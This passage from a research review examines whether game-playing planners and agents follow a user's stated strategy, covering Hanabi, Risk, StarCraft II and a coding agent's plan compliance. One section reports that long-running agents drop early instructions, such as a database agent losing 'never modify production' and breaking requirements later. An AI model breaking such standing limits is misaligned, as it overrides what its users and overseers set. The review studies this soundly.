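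*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) prints the same kind of term with the same wrong sign. It keeps a tree search close to an *anchor policy* learned from human games, on the grounds that staying close to human play is valuable in itself. In chess and Go, the search played better than the best existing models of human play and predicted human moves more accurately.

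*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) gives the formula with a minus sign, along with its solution:

$$\pi(a) \propto p_{\text{LM}}(a)\, \exp\!\big(Q(a)/\lambda\big)$$

Under this rule, A and B become equally likely at the same weight of 0.028, but the probability of picking B rises gradually with the weight. If these are the only two plans, a planner with a weight of 0.05 picks B about 75% of the time in the first position and about 3% of the time in the second. So even in the first position, where the weight favours the strategy, the planner would drop it in about a quarter of games.

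### Say-Select and Hanabi

Hu and Sadigh first tested InstructRL on Say-Select, a small game they designed. Two players face five balls, each worth +1 or −1. Alice can see the values and says a number from 1 to 5. Bob, who can't see them, picks a ball or ends the game. After Bob picks a ball, it goes back on the table with a value of −1. Many codes between Alice and Bob earn a perfect score, and ordinary Q-learning often finds one that a person would struggle to guess.

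Bob's instruction was "I should select the same number as my partner", and the weight was 0.25. In all 10 training runs, the pair learned the natural code, in which Bob picks the ball Alice names and quits when Alice repeats a number. The instruction doesn't mention quitting, and the small language model in this experiment couldn't work out when to quit, so Bob learned that from the game reward. A hard constraint with the same wording would have forced Bob to keep picking worthless balls.

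The larger test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They must play the cards of each colour in rising order, and can use a limited supply of hints to tell a partner which cards have a certain colour or rank. Experienced players often agree that a colour hint means "play this card" and a rank hint means "keep it", though the reverse works equally well.

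For each convention, Hu and Sadigh asked GPT-3.5 questions such as whether the agent should play a certain card after its partner's last move. They stored the yes or no answers and used them throughout training. The resulting agents mostly gave the type of hint named in their instruction. When paired with copies of themselves, they played about as well as agents trained without an instruction. The Q-learning versions averaged 23.78 out of 25 points with the colour instruction, 23.92 with the rank instruction and 23.96 without one.

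Ten people then played one game in each of three conditions:

| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without an instruction | 9.80 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden from the person | 7.80 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown to the person | 18.70 | 1 of 10 |

A lost game scores zero, and the other games averaged between 19.5 and 20.8 points in all three conditions, so the overall averages mostly reflect how often the pair lost. Knowing the convention therefore mainly prevented misunderstandings that ended the game.

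The instruction helped only when the person knew it. The researchers wrote both instructions, so participants didn't choose the strategy. The study is good evidence that people play better with an agent whose strategy they know, but weaker evidence that an agent will follow a strategy the person brings to the game. Still, participants rated how well the agent's play matched its instruction 6 out of 7 on average.

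### When the strategy costs wins

InstructRL suits Hanabi because following the instruction barely lowers the score. In the Q-learning version, the yes or no answers give an approved action an advantage of exactly $\lambda$ over a rejected one. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.15 and halves after every 50,000 training batches, so in the last of five stages it is about 0.009, while a correctly played card is worth one point. An alternative that gains even a hundredth of a point would then beat the instructed action. The agents presumably keep their convention because their partners have learned it too, so breaking it would lose points.

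A Risk player's strategy has no such partner to support it. With the same schedule and the probabilities from the example, the weight would be 0.15, 0.075 and 0.0375 in the first three stages, and the planner would choose plan B. In the fourth stage, the weight would fall to 0.019, below the threshold of 0.028, and the planner would go back to plan A. A designer who wants the planner to follow a strategy that scores worse on the generic objective has to keep the weight high, or let it rise whenever the planner falls short of the strategy.

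In *Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Wang and Wu (2022) trained an agent to win a real-time strategy game while strictly following commands such as "attack", even poor ones. They used a constraint in training instead of a fixed weight. They report that the agent followed commands consistently and won more often than the methods they compared it with.

Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, trained one policy to follow 16 commands in MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game. The policy takes the current commands as an input, so it can choose different actions in the same situation. Each command has a test of success and a target success rate of 80%. A command's weight in training rises while the policy misses that target and falls once the policy exceeds it.

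The researchers then replayed games from the same position with different commands. When told to build light units, the policy won all 8 games against one opponent. When told to build heavy units, it built only heavy military units and lost all 8. That may suit a user who likes heavy units, but not one who expects them to win games. Training on commands didn't make the policy weak in general, though. With well-chosen commands, it won 97% of its games against a strong opponent it had never trained against, while a policy with the same training budget but no commands won 55%.

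### Rewards that a language model writes or judges

A language model can also supply the reward, as GPT-3 does in *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023). The user describes the desired behaviour or gives a few examples with short explanations. During training, a program describes in words what the agent did, GPT-3 answers whether this matches what the user wants, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for yes and 0 for no.

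In a negotiation game about dividing books, hats and balls, GPT-3 judged the agent's style correctly about 90% of the time after seeing three examples. Agents trained on these judgments showed the requested style in about 80% of cases, close to the 84% for agents trained on an exact definition of the style. In a simpler game about splitting money, one example was enough if it came with an explanation, but without the explanation GPT-3's accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points.

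The judge's answer is the whole reward here, so no other score competes with the user's style. Agents trained to be push-overs finished almost three points behind their partners on average. In Risk, the same design would reward a planner for defending Purple even if the planner lost. The language model must also understand the whole game and its history, which limits the design to short games, as Hu and Sadigh point out.

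Kwon and colleagues also had 10 people choose a negotiation style and rate the resulting agents. The average rating was 3.72 out of 5, compared with 1.56 for agents trained on the opposite style. The opposite style is a weak baseline, and the study didn't include ratings for an agent with no style.

Later systems often have the language model write the reward as program code, which designers can add to the reward for completing the task. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) split this code into two parts. One rewards the choice of the next subtask and can depend on the previous one, while the other rewards how the agent carries out each subtask. In a simulated rescue mission, the agent had to deliver all supplies of one type before switching to another. This rule has the same structure as "pick one opponent and stick with them". A reward based only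 on the current state and action can't express either rule.

GPT-4o wrote the rewards. Among those that still let the agent finish the mission, 77% of the two-part rewards made the agent follow this rule perfectly, compared with 12.5% of the ordinary ones. In a cooking task, an ordinary reward could in principle have expressed the preferred chopping order, but only 10% of the ordinary rewards that left the task achievable produced that order, compared with 93% of the two-part ones. People who watched videos of the rescue agents also rated the two-part version higher, giving it 4.64 out of 5 overall and the ordinary version 3.46.

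Other methods check or revise the reward. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025), a language model sets the weights of a reward based on a user's request, such as "drive fast without leaving the track". It then adjusts the weights using statistics on the trained agent, but each adjustment requires another full training run. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a language model to label preferences according to the user's objective, then learns a reward from those labels. In nearly all settings, the learned reward matched the true objective better than one requested directly from the language model, but learning it took many more model calls.

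### Steering a StarCraft II agent

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, so they may well want to change strategy mid-game. In *TacticCraft*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) keep a strong existing agent's network fixed and train only small added modules, which receive nine numbers describing the desired tactics. After 1,000 rounds of training, the four versions beat the game's built-in opponent 81% to 89% of the time. After 7,000 rounds, the three versions with reported results won only 14% to 18% of the time.

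The researchers suggest that the agent specialised in certain tactics at the expense of general strength. But they don't report how often it followed the requested tactics, so the decline could also mean that it simply became a worse player. The printed training formula only penalises departures from the original agent. This penalty is already zero at the start of training, because the new modules have no effect yet, so the formula doesn't explain how the agent learns any tactics.

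*Adaptive Command* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids training. Its system plays by following a *behaviour tree*, a hand-written structure of conditions and actions. The player talks to a language model, which recommends a ready-made strategy at the start and proposes changes to the tree during play. For example, if the player asks for an air-based army, the model suggests suitable flying units, and the system changes its play once the player agrees. The player can also control units directly.

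Twelve people each played three games with the system and three without it, against the built-in opponent:

| Players | Wins without the system | Wins with it | Instruction following (1–5) | Helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0% | 42% | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Intermediate | 58% | 75% | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Experts | 100% | 100% | 2.8 | 3.1 |

Each percentage comes from only 12 games, so the intermediate players' gain is two extra wins. The novices' gain is clearer, but the behaviour tree may have won those games by playing competently, regardless of the strategy the novice asked for.

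The players rated helpfulness, while the research team rated how well the system followed instructions. The paper suggests that the experts' scores were low because their strategies and instructions were more sophisticated. The behaviour tree probably contributes, because it can only do what its designers wrote into it. It may have a branch for "build an air army" but none for an expert's precise timing, even if the language model understands the request. The experts also won every game without help, so the system could do little to improve their results.

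### Compared with constraints

A filter on actions guarantees that a plan meets a constraint, provided that the constraint is correct and a program can check it, whereas a weighted instruction doesn't. Success-rate targets come closer to a guarantee, but the rates can be misleading. In the policy trained by Leenders and colleagues, the command to go on the offensive had a success rate of 79% at the end of training, yet it didn't move the army forward in the replayed games. The game allowed this command only once an army existed, so training measured it mostly in situations where the test was easy to pass.

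Weighted methods tolerate some mistranslations better than hard filters do. In Hanabi, a simpler wording of the instructions led GPT-3.5 to answer about 3% of the questions wrongly, but the trained agents played almost identically. When Hu and Sadigh flipped answers at random, 10% to 15% could be wrong without a noticeable drop in the agents' performance. A hard filter would have blocked the correct action whenever the model wrongly answered no.

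But the game reward can only correct mistakes that cost points. If the language model confused colour with rank throughout, the agent would learn the wrong convention and score just as well. Rewards in code have a similar weakness. In one of Qian and colleagues' household tasks, the agent was supposed to avoid a stool on its way to fetch or deliver an egg. The ordinary rewards penalised being near the stool only when the agent picked up or put down the egg, so the agent didn't avoid it. Qian and colleagues discard code that fails to run and rewards that stop the agent from finishing its task, but neither check detects this error. *Masked IRL* (2025) found that reward models that take the instruction as an extra input easily overfit to accidental patterns in the data. Results were as good or better when a language model marked which features of the situation mattered.

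The main drawback of these methods is the training they require. A planner that filters actions needs only a new translation for each strategy, while InstructRL and most language-based rewards need a new training run, and often several to find a suitable weight. In one example from Ramirez and colleagues, finding a suitable penalty took seven runs, while a constrained method can find a solution in one. Qian and colleagues recommend reward design for requirements that stay fairly stable, so that the training effort is spread over many uses.

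This also makes it hard to change strategy midway. Hu and Sadigh tried adding the language model's preferences to a trained Hanabi agent without further training. Its average score with a partner that followed the colour convention rose only from 21.86 to 22.04, and larger weights made its own play worse. The MicroRTS policy can switch commands during a game because it was trained on all 16, but a command outside that list would need more training. Adaptive Command can also switch strategy immediately, within the limits of its behaviour tree. A filter is simpler for a Risk user who says "avoid Red for now" and later changes their mind, because the planner can drop the constraint before its next search.

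## How is adherence measured against what the user meant?

A planner can drift from the user's strategy whether it filters its actions or only favours those that fit an instruction. Researchers can't observe what a user meant, so they compare the plan with something they can observe. The Risk studies use three standards: the constraints a program extracted from the user's description, the moves the user made by hand under the same strategy, and the user's own judgement of the plan. The same plan can do well by one standard and badly by another.

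### A published failure

Alrashedy and colleagues print a case in which their planner went wrong. The user wanted troops on three continents, in one country on each, with two routes into Purple. The user and the planner each placed 14 troops:

| Territory | User | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Purple_A | 4 | 5 |
| Red_B | 5 | 0 |
| Red_C | 0 | 4 |
| Blue_C | 5 | 0 |
| Blue_A | 0 | 5 |

The planner occupied one country on each of the same three continents as the user, but its countries in Red and Blue don't border Purple. According to the map connections that Tambwekar and colleagues list, the user's Red_B connects to Purple_E and Blue_C connects to Purple_A, so the user could enter Purple from two sides. The planner's Red_C connects outside Red only to Yellow_B and Blue_B, and its Blue_A connects outside Blue only to Yellow_C, so White would need at least one extra move to enter Purple from either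 territory.

### Checking the extracted constraints

The simplest check tests the finished plan against the constraints that the program extracted. A computer can do this for thousands of plans, and it reveals when a planner drops a constraint during the search. It doesn't reveal whether the language model translated the user's strategy correctly. If the model turned this user's strategy into "Place 5 troops on Blue_A" and two similar orders, the planner's placement satisfies all three and gets a perfect score, even if they misstate what the user meant. The final validation step in Constraints-of-Thought deletes actions that break a constraint, so its plans should do well on this check whatever the user meant.

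Researchers can avoid this circularity by using the constraints that users entered on the form. In the failure case, the closest template is "be able to reach a given continent in one move", but it has no blank for the number of routes, and a lenient program might pass the planner's placement because White already has troops on Purple_A. Users also make mistakes on the form, and Tambwekar and colleagues had to correct entries that named the wrong continent.

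Constraint checks are also coarse. If a user wants at least seven troops on a border, a plan that puts six there fails just as a plan that puts none there does. Satisfying a loose constraint such as "have troops on Purple" is very weak evidence that a planner followed the user's strategy, because almost any placement would pass.

### Distance from the user's own moves

Comparing the plan with the user's own moves measures adherence without relying on the translation. Alrashedy and colleagues use the *Earth Mover's Distance* (EMD) to compare the planner's troop placement in Risk with the one the user made by hand in the 2023 dataset. EMD treats two distributions as piles of earth and finds the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work depends on how much earth moves and how far. Here the earth is troops, and a lower score means the two placements are closer.

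Let $p_i$ be the share of the planner's troops on territory $i$, and $q_j$ the share of the user's troops on territory $j$. A set of moves $f$ shifts a share $f_{ij}$ from $i$ to $j$, and each unit of that move costs $d_{ij}$. Then

$$\text{EMD}(p,q) = \min_{f \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\,d_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j f_{ij} = p_i, \quad \sum_i f_{ij} = q_j$$

The two conditions ensure that the moves start from the planner's placement and end at the user's. The values $d_{ij}$ are called the *ground distance*, and whoever uses the measure has to choose them.

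The simplest ground distance is 1 between any two different territories and 0 for troops that stay put. In the failure case, four troops on Purple_A can stay. Five troops move from Blue_A to Blue_C, four move from Red_C to Red_B, and the remaining one on Purple_A moves to Red_B. That makes 10 moves for 14 troops, so the EMD is 10/14, or 0.71. With this ground distance, the score is the share of troops in the wrong place, so it can't exceed 1.

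A researcher might prefer to charge less for near misses, for example half price for a move within a continent. The failure case then costs 9 × 0.5 + 1 = 5.5, for an EMD of 0.39. The table compares it with two invented placements for the same user:

| Placement | Three continents? | Two routes into Purple? | EMD, all moves cost 1 | EMD, half price within a continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner: Purple_A 5, Red_C 4, Blue_A 5 | Yes | No | 0.71 | 0.39 |
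| Purple_A 14 | No | No | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Purple_A 10, Red_B 2, Blue_C 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.43 | 0.43 |

When all ground distances are equal, the planner's placement ties with one that ignores the strategy completely. Halving some of them separates those two, but it also ranks the planner's placement ahead of the only one in the table that gives the user both routes. Neither version accounts for the routes, because both measure where troops are, not what they can do from there.

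Alrashedy and colleagues don't say which ground distance they used. It can't be a distance of 1 between every pair of territories, applied to shares of troops, because some of their average scores are above 1. Their formula for scoring placements uses a distance between territories for the goal of keeping troops together. But it divides that distance by the longest one on the map, so an EMD built on it couldn't exceed 1 either. We can therefore use their scores to rank methods, but we can't convert a score of 0.51 into a number of misplaced troops.

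### Scores in Risk

Alrashedy and colleagues compared eleven methods with six language models. The table gives the average EMD for the most informative methods. A direct prompt requests only a placement, while a chain-of-thought prompt requests step-by-step reasoning first. "Best prompt" is the lowest EMD for each model among all the prompting methods, which also include prompts that make the model check its answer or fill in constraint templates.

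| Model | Direct prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt | Best prompt | Intent–constraint pairs, no search | Plain tree search | Tree search with chain of thought | Tree search with intent–constraint pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
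| LLaMA 3.3 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

Constrained tree search comes closest to the users' placements with every model. With GPT-4.1, its EMD is 0.51, a third lower than the 0.76 of plain tree search. Its lead over the best prompt is much smaller: 0.03 for GPT-4.1, and 0.01 to 0.14 across the six models. Even if every move counted as 1, a difference of 0.03 would amount to less than half a troop out of 14.

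Plain tree search is a weak baseline because, with all six models, including GPT-4.1, it does worse than directly asking the model for a placement. Much of the large gain over plain search therefore comes from making up for losses that the search itself caused. The search may do badly because its scoring formula is a poor guide to what people choose. A method that has the language model write a formal optimisation problem also does badly, with scores from 0.81 to 1.15.

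The intent–constraint pairs help only when they guide a search. None of the six models does better than with a direct prompt when it writes the pairs and then gives a placement without searching.

Constrained search scored slightly worse with the newer GPT-5.2 than with GPT-4.1 (0.54 against 0.51, where lower is better). One pair of models is weak evidence, but the result would make sense if the remaining distance came mostly from what users left unsaid, which a better model can't read in the text.

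Alrashedy and colleagues also ran significance tests on the GPT-4.1 results. The choice among the three tree-search methods has a clearly significant effect on EMD, but it explains only 4.6% of the variation in scores. The choice among prompting methods explains 1.3%. The rest comes from differences between examples and from chance. Neither test compares constrained search with a prompt, where the gap is small.

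The same method also beat plain tree search outside Risk, usually by a little. With GPT-4.1, it raised accuracy on one set of school mathematics problems from 95.0% to 96.2%, and on a harder set from 82.2% to 83.1%. The gain on graduate-level science questions was larger, from 65.1% to 70.2%. These problems have the same correct answer for every user, so the results can't be used to measure adherence to a user's strategy, only how well the search works.

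### Which part does the work?

In an *ablation*, researchers remove one part of a system at a time to see how much it contributes. Alrashedy and colleagues did this on 200 Risk examples with GPT-4.1:

| Version | EMD |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.51 |
| Without constraints | 0.52 |
| Without intents | 0.53 |
| Without verification | 0.53 |
| Without intents or constraints | 0.79 |

Removing both the plain-language intents and the executable constraints returns the planner to roughly the level of plain tree search, but removing either one alone makes almost no difference. This casts doubt on the paper's main claim that *executable* constraints make the method work. Without them, the planner does nearly as well with intents such as "Block the entrance from Red", which a program can't use to filter actions. Most of the gain may come from breaking the strategy into steps, whether or not they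 are executable. The differences of 0.01 and 0.02 could also be due to chance, since they are small and the table gives no margins of error.

An earlier ablation, by contrast, favored strict enforcement. In the first version of the paper, the team tested GPT-4 on 150 examples and compared constraints that the model could ignore with constraints that it had to satisfy before the system would accept its answer. Strict enforcement raised accuracy from 76% to 87% and the F1 score from 0.70 to 0.78. Limiting the search depth to the number of constraints also raised accuracy, from 82% to 87%. The two ablations used different models and measures, so they don't strictly contradict each other. GPT-4.1 may have followed optional guidance more faithfully than GPT-4, which would leave less room for enforcement to improve the results.

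Alrashedy and colleagues also added errors to the constraints and report that the planner's performance stays stable when the errors are moderate, though they show the results only in a graph, without the values. They fairly describe this as robustness, but the later ablation suggests that the planner depends little on the constraints. Its performance drops by only 0.01 when all of them are removed, so a few wrong ones would probably not lower it much.

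A further test compared applying the constraints during the search with applying them to the finished plan. Applying them during the search gave an EMD of 0.75 instead of 0.86 and took 9.8 seconds instead of 13.6, which supports filtering early. Both EMDs are well above the 0.51 to 0.59 for constrained search in the main comparison, so this test presumably used a different set-up, and its figures are only comparable with each other.

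Constrained search prunes the actions it considers, but it is still slower than plain tree search because the language model has to write more text. With GPT-4.1, plain tree search took an average of 20.9 seconds per example, constrained search 27.6, and tree search with chain of thought 37.0.

### One placement as the answer key

The EMD scores treat one placement as correct, although a strategy usually allows many. In the failure case, the user could have put ten troops on Purple_A and two on each of the others and still met every stated aim. The precision and recall of the extracted constraints share this weakness. Alrashedy and colleagues inspected 100 examples by hand and found that most errors in the extracted constraints came from ambiguous descriptions or goals that the user hadn't fully specified.

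It is hard to tell how good a score of 0.51 is because the comparison covers eleven automated methods but no human reader. If people who read the same descriptions placed their troops at an average distance of 0.50, the planner would be about as good as a person at this task, but if they averaged 0.20, it would be much worse. The 114 people in the 2023 evaluation read other players' strategies, but they filled in goals and constraints instead of placing troops, so their answers don't show how well people would do at placement.

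A low score could also reflect the map more than the user's strategy. The dataset uses only 15 maps, with about 70 examples for each. If most people on a map prefer the same few empty territories, a planner could get fairly close to all their placements without reading any strategy. Researchers could test this by comparing the planner's placement for one user with other users' placements on the same map. If it were about as close to theirs as to that user's own, the planner would have learned what people generally do rather than what this user wanted.

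The descriptions also contain part of the answer. Participants wrote them after placing their troops, so the text often mentions the placement. The user in the opening example wrote that all the troops were in Purple and that seven were on Purple_E. A planner that copies these two facts has only seven troops left to divide between Purple_C and Purple_D, and can't do worse than 0.36 if every move counts as 1. Another participant wrote that they wanted four troops on Green_A. In real use, the user describes the strategy before any placement exists, so the planner has to work out more by itself.

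Users can also misplay their own strategy. Participants didn't need experience with Risk, and those who failed the rules quiz three times were shown the answers. One user in the dataset wanted to control Red and keep its borders as strong as possible. They put seven troops on Red_B and seven on Red_C, which both lead out of Red, but the only way in is through Red_A.

Suppose another user has the same strategy, finds all of Red empty and makes the same placement. That placement is now a mistake because it leaves the entrance open. A planner that puts ten troops on Red_A and two on each of the other territories holds the whole continent and guards the entrance, which is what this user asked for. Its EMD is 0.71 with equal costs, the same as in the published failure. To get a perfect score, the planner would have to copy the user's placement and leave the entrance open.

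The user's placement covers only the opening, so testing whether a planner follows "beat Black first" would require scoring the order of events over a whole game.

### Asking the user

The most direct approach is to let people use the planner and ask whether it followed their strategy. Alrashedy and colleagues did this with 18 participants, who had an average age of 21.7 and varied experience with Risk, games and AI. Each participant played White against two opponents that followed simple programmed rules. Participants described a strategy in a chat window, and the planner proposed a plan that they could accept or ask to change. On later turns, they could keep their strategy or give a new one.

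The system ran in the three modes described earlier: aligned, agnostic (it plays only to win) and adversarial (it works against the strategy). The adversarial mode was included to check whether people would call any system aligned as long as it seemed to respond to them. Participants rated alignment, trust, usability and transparency on seven-point scales.

The table gives the differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings. Researchers usually call a value above 0.8 large.

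| Rating | Aligned over agnostic | Aligned over adversarial | Agnostic over adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 2.19 | 1.67 | −0.43 |
| Trust | 1.76 | 1.51 | −0.26 |
| Usability | 1.52 | 0.89 | −0.61 |
| Transparency | 1.29 | 0.90 | −0.39 |

Participants could tell when the planner was following their strategy. They rated the aligned mode higher than the agnostic and adversarial modes on every measure, and all eight differences were statistically significant. On the usability scale, for example, the aligned mode scored 1.83 points above the agnostic mode and 1.07 above the adversarial mode.

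Participants couldn't reliably tell a planner that ignored the strategy from one that opposed it. None of the differences between those two modes is significant, and for alignment the p-value is 0.814, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the paper numbers the modes in the order it describes them, the negative differences mean that participants rated the adversarial mode slightly higher on all four measures, though this may be chance. With 18 ratings per mode, a standard test would detect a medium-sized difference (a *d* of 0.5) only about 30% of the time.

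The adversarial mode's lead over the agnostic mode has a plausible explanation. The lead is largest on usability, and one item on that scale measures whether the user could easily predict how changes to the strategy description would affect the system's decisions. An adversarial planner does react to such changes, though not as the user intends, while an agnostic planner never does. The same item also favors the aligned mode over the agnostic one, so part of the usability result follows from how the researchers defined the modes.

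The statistical tests don't match the design of the study, because they assume independent ratings and each of the 18 participants rated all three modes. Someone who tends to give high marks will give them to every mode, so the ratings aren't independent. For usability, the paper reports F(2,51) = 10.23. The 51 error degrees of freedom come from treating all 54 ratings as independent, and an analysis that accounted for the repeated ratings would have 34. The test for trust and alignment, Kruskal–Wallis, also assumes independent groups. The usual alternative for repeated ratings is Friedman's test, which Tambwekar and colleagues used in 2023 to compare their model with people and GPT-3.5.

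Wrongly treating repeated ratings as independent usually makes a test less sensitive, because differences between generous and strict raters count as noise. The main result, the large advantages of the aligned mode, would therefore most likely survive a better analysis. The test found no difference between the agnostic and adversarial modes, but a more sensitive one might have.

Problems of this kind are common. In *Four Years in Review*, Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020) found that only 3 of 110 papers from four years of the main conference on human–robot interaction had both designed their rating scales properly and tested them correctly. They admit that their own earlier work fell short too. One of them, Matthew Gombolay, also co-wrote Constraints-of-Thought, which follows much of their advice. For example, it checks whether the items on a scale agree with each other and whether the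 ratings meet some other assumptions of its statistical tests. However, its table of agreement between items covers transparency, usability and trust but omits alignment, the rating that matters most here.

### What ratings reward

A high alignment rating doesn't always mean the plan fits the strategy. *Towards the design of user-centric strategy recommendation systems for collaborative Human-AI tasks* describes a series of pilot tests in which researchers asked people three questions about how they would play Risk, used the answers to choose one of eight strategies, and asked them how well it matched their own. The rating questionnaire had four statements, two positive (such as "The suggestions paid attention to my strategy") and two negative (such as "The suggestions ignored my preferred strategy").

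In the first pilot, 12 people saw only the matching strategy and rated it 5.44 out of 7 on average. The researchers worried that people might be agreeing with whatever they saw, so in the next pilot they also showed each person the reverse of the matching strategy. Three people rated the matching strategy 6.33 and its reverse 5.42. The sample was tiny, but such a high score for the opposite of what someone wants is a bad sign for the method. The researchers then showed both strategies side by side so that people could compare them.

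People's general tendency to agree may explain part of this. Schrum and colleagues cite an experiment in which 60% of participants agreed with a statement, and 60% also agreed when the researchers reworded it to mean the opposite. The three-mode study is partly protected against this bias because each participant tried all the modes and could compare them. The low ratings for the adversarial mode show that participants weren't agreeing with everything.

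Ratings of different qualities also tend to rise and fall together. In the main study of strategy recommendations, which had 60 participants, those who rated the suggestions as better aligned with their preferences also rated the system as more intelligent and more usable. Similarly, in the three-mode study, the modes came in the same order on all four scales. Participants may have formed one overall impression of each mode and based all four ratings on it. If so, a planner could raise its alignment rating by being pleasant to use or seeming clever, without following the strategy any better.

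A good explanation could have the same effect. Constraints-of-Thought attaches a plain-language intent to every step, so a planner could put seven troops on Red_C and give the reason "Open a second route into Purple". A user who doesn't check the map might accept the step, even though Red_C has no direct link to Purple. Researchers could test for this effect by asking people to rate plans with the intents hidden, or with intents from a different plan.

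Alrashedy and colleagues conclude that the intent–constraint pairs improve transparency, trust and alignment, but their study compares a planner that follows the strategy with two that don't, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the pairs. A direct prompt is also meant to follow the strategy, and it produces placements nearly as close to the users' own, so people might have liked it just as much. The study better supports the simpler claim that people notice and value a planner that does what they ask.

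How people act on a plan may be more informative than how they rate it. Participants could already reject a proposal and ask for changes, so the researchers could have counted corrections in each mode, much as the ship-route study counted attempts before a user accepted a plan. Few corrections would suggest that the planner followed the user's strategy, although some users accept a plan because they are tired of correcting it.

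The paper doesn't report how often each mode won. The agnostic mode was supposed to show what a planner does when its only objective is to win, but without win rates we can't tell whether it was good at winning. If it won more often, participants preferred the aligned mode even though they won fewer games with it. If it played badly, some participants may have rated it low because they disliked losing, regardless of what they thought about their strategy.

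## Do agents keep to a given plan over a long task?

The Risk studies mostly judge adherence from an opening placement or a plan for one turn. A whole game takes many more decisions, and so does much of the work people give to *agents*. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, has a program carry it out, and reads the result before choosing again. The user usually states the strategy once, at the start, and most systems do nothing to enforce it. The model chooses each action from whatever is in its context, where recent error messages or dice results may have more influence than a strategy stated 80 steps earlier.

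*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how an early instruction to a database agent, such as "never modify production", can drop out of the model's context or lose its influence as newer messages accumulate. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), agents that notice a requirement at the start sometimes break it many steps later while fixing something else. A Risk planner with the same weakness might stay out of Red for six turns and then attack it on the seventh because the latest map shows a weak garrison there.

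### One coding agent, eight plans

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured how closely a coding agent follows its plan in 21,120 runs. The agent, SWE-agent, fixes reported bugs in real software. Its standard instructions contain a plan with four phases:

1. **Navigate:** find and read the relevant code.
2. **Reproduce:** write a new test that fails because of the bug.
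3. **Patch:** edit the code.
4. **Validate:** run the new test, and write others, to check the fix.

The researchers ran the agent with four language models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) and eight versions of the plan. Besides the standard plan, they tried no plan, a plan without reproduction and a plan without validation. Two versions added a phase, either running the project's existing tests at the start and end or writing a closing summary. Another put patching before reproduction, and the last repeated the standard plan every five steps.

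The team used 497 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set, and 31 from the harder SWE-bench Pro. The total number of runs is consistent with each of the four models attempting every bug 10 times, three times with the standard plan and once with each other version (528 × 4 × 10 = 21,120).

A program labels every action with its phase. To check the labels, two of the researchers classified 320 actions by hand, and they agreed almost perfectly with each other and with the program.

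### Three measures of compliance

Liu and colleagues score each run in three ways:

- *Phase compliance* (PPC) is the share of the planned phases that appear in the run.
- *Order compliance* (POC) is the largest number of phases whose first appearances follow the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases. Returning to an earlier phase costs nothing.
- *Phase fidelity* (PPF) is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases that are in the plan, the run or both. It falls when the agent does something outside the plan.

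The overall score is their geometric mean:

$$\text{PC} = (\text{PPC} \times \text{POC} \times \text{PPF})^{1/3}$$

Suppose an agent writes its reproduction test before reading the code, then navigates, patches and validates. All four phases are present, so PPC is 1, and the agent does nothing outside the plan, so PPF is 1. Navigation, patching and validation follow the planned order, but reproduction comes too early, so POC is 3/4. The overall score is 0.75^(1/3), or 0.91.

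Another agent navigates, patches and submits its fix without any tests. PPC is 2/4. POC is also 2/4 because a missing phase can't count as in order, even though the agent completed the other two in the right order. The overall score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.63. Skipping a phase therefore lowers the overall score more than misplacing one. Both cases come from real runs that failed to fix the bug.

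An agent that completes the whole plan and also runs the existing tests, which is good practice, gets a PPF of 4/5 and an overall score of 0.93. That score is only slightly better than that of the agent that started in the wrong place. The measures also ignore how well the agent carries out a phase, so a useless test counts as much as a good one.

### Differences between models

The table gives the average overall score for six versions of the plan. In each cell, the first number is for runs that fixed the bug and the second for runs that didn't.

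| Plan | Devstral-small | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard plus summary | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.68 / 0.44 |
| Standard, repeated every five steps | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.42 |
| Existing tests at start and end | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.65 / 0.34 |
| Patch before reproduction | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.49 |
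| No reproduction | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.76 / 0.63 |
| No validation | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.68 / 0.46 |

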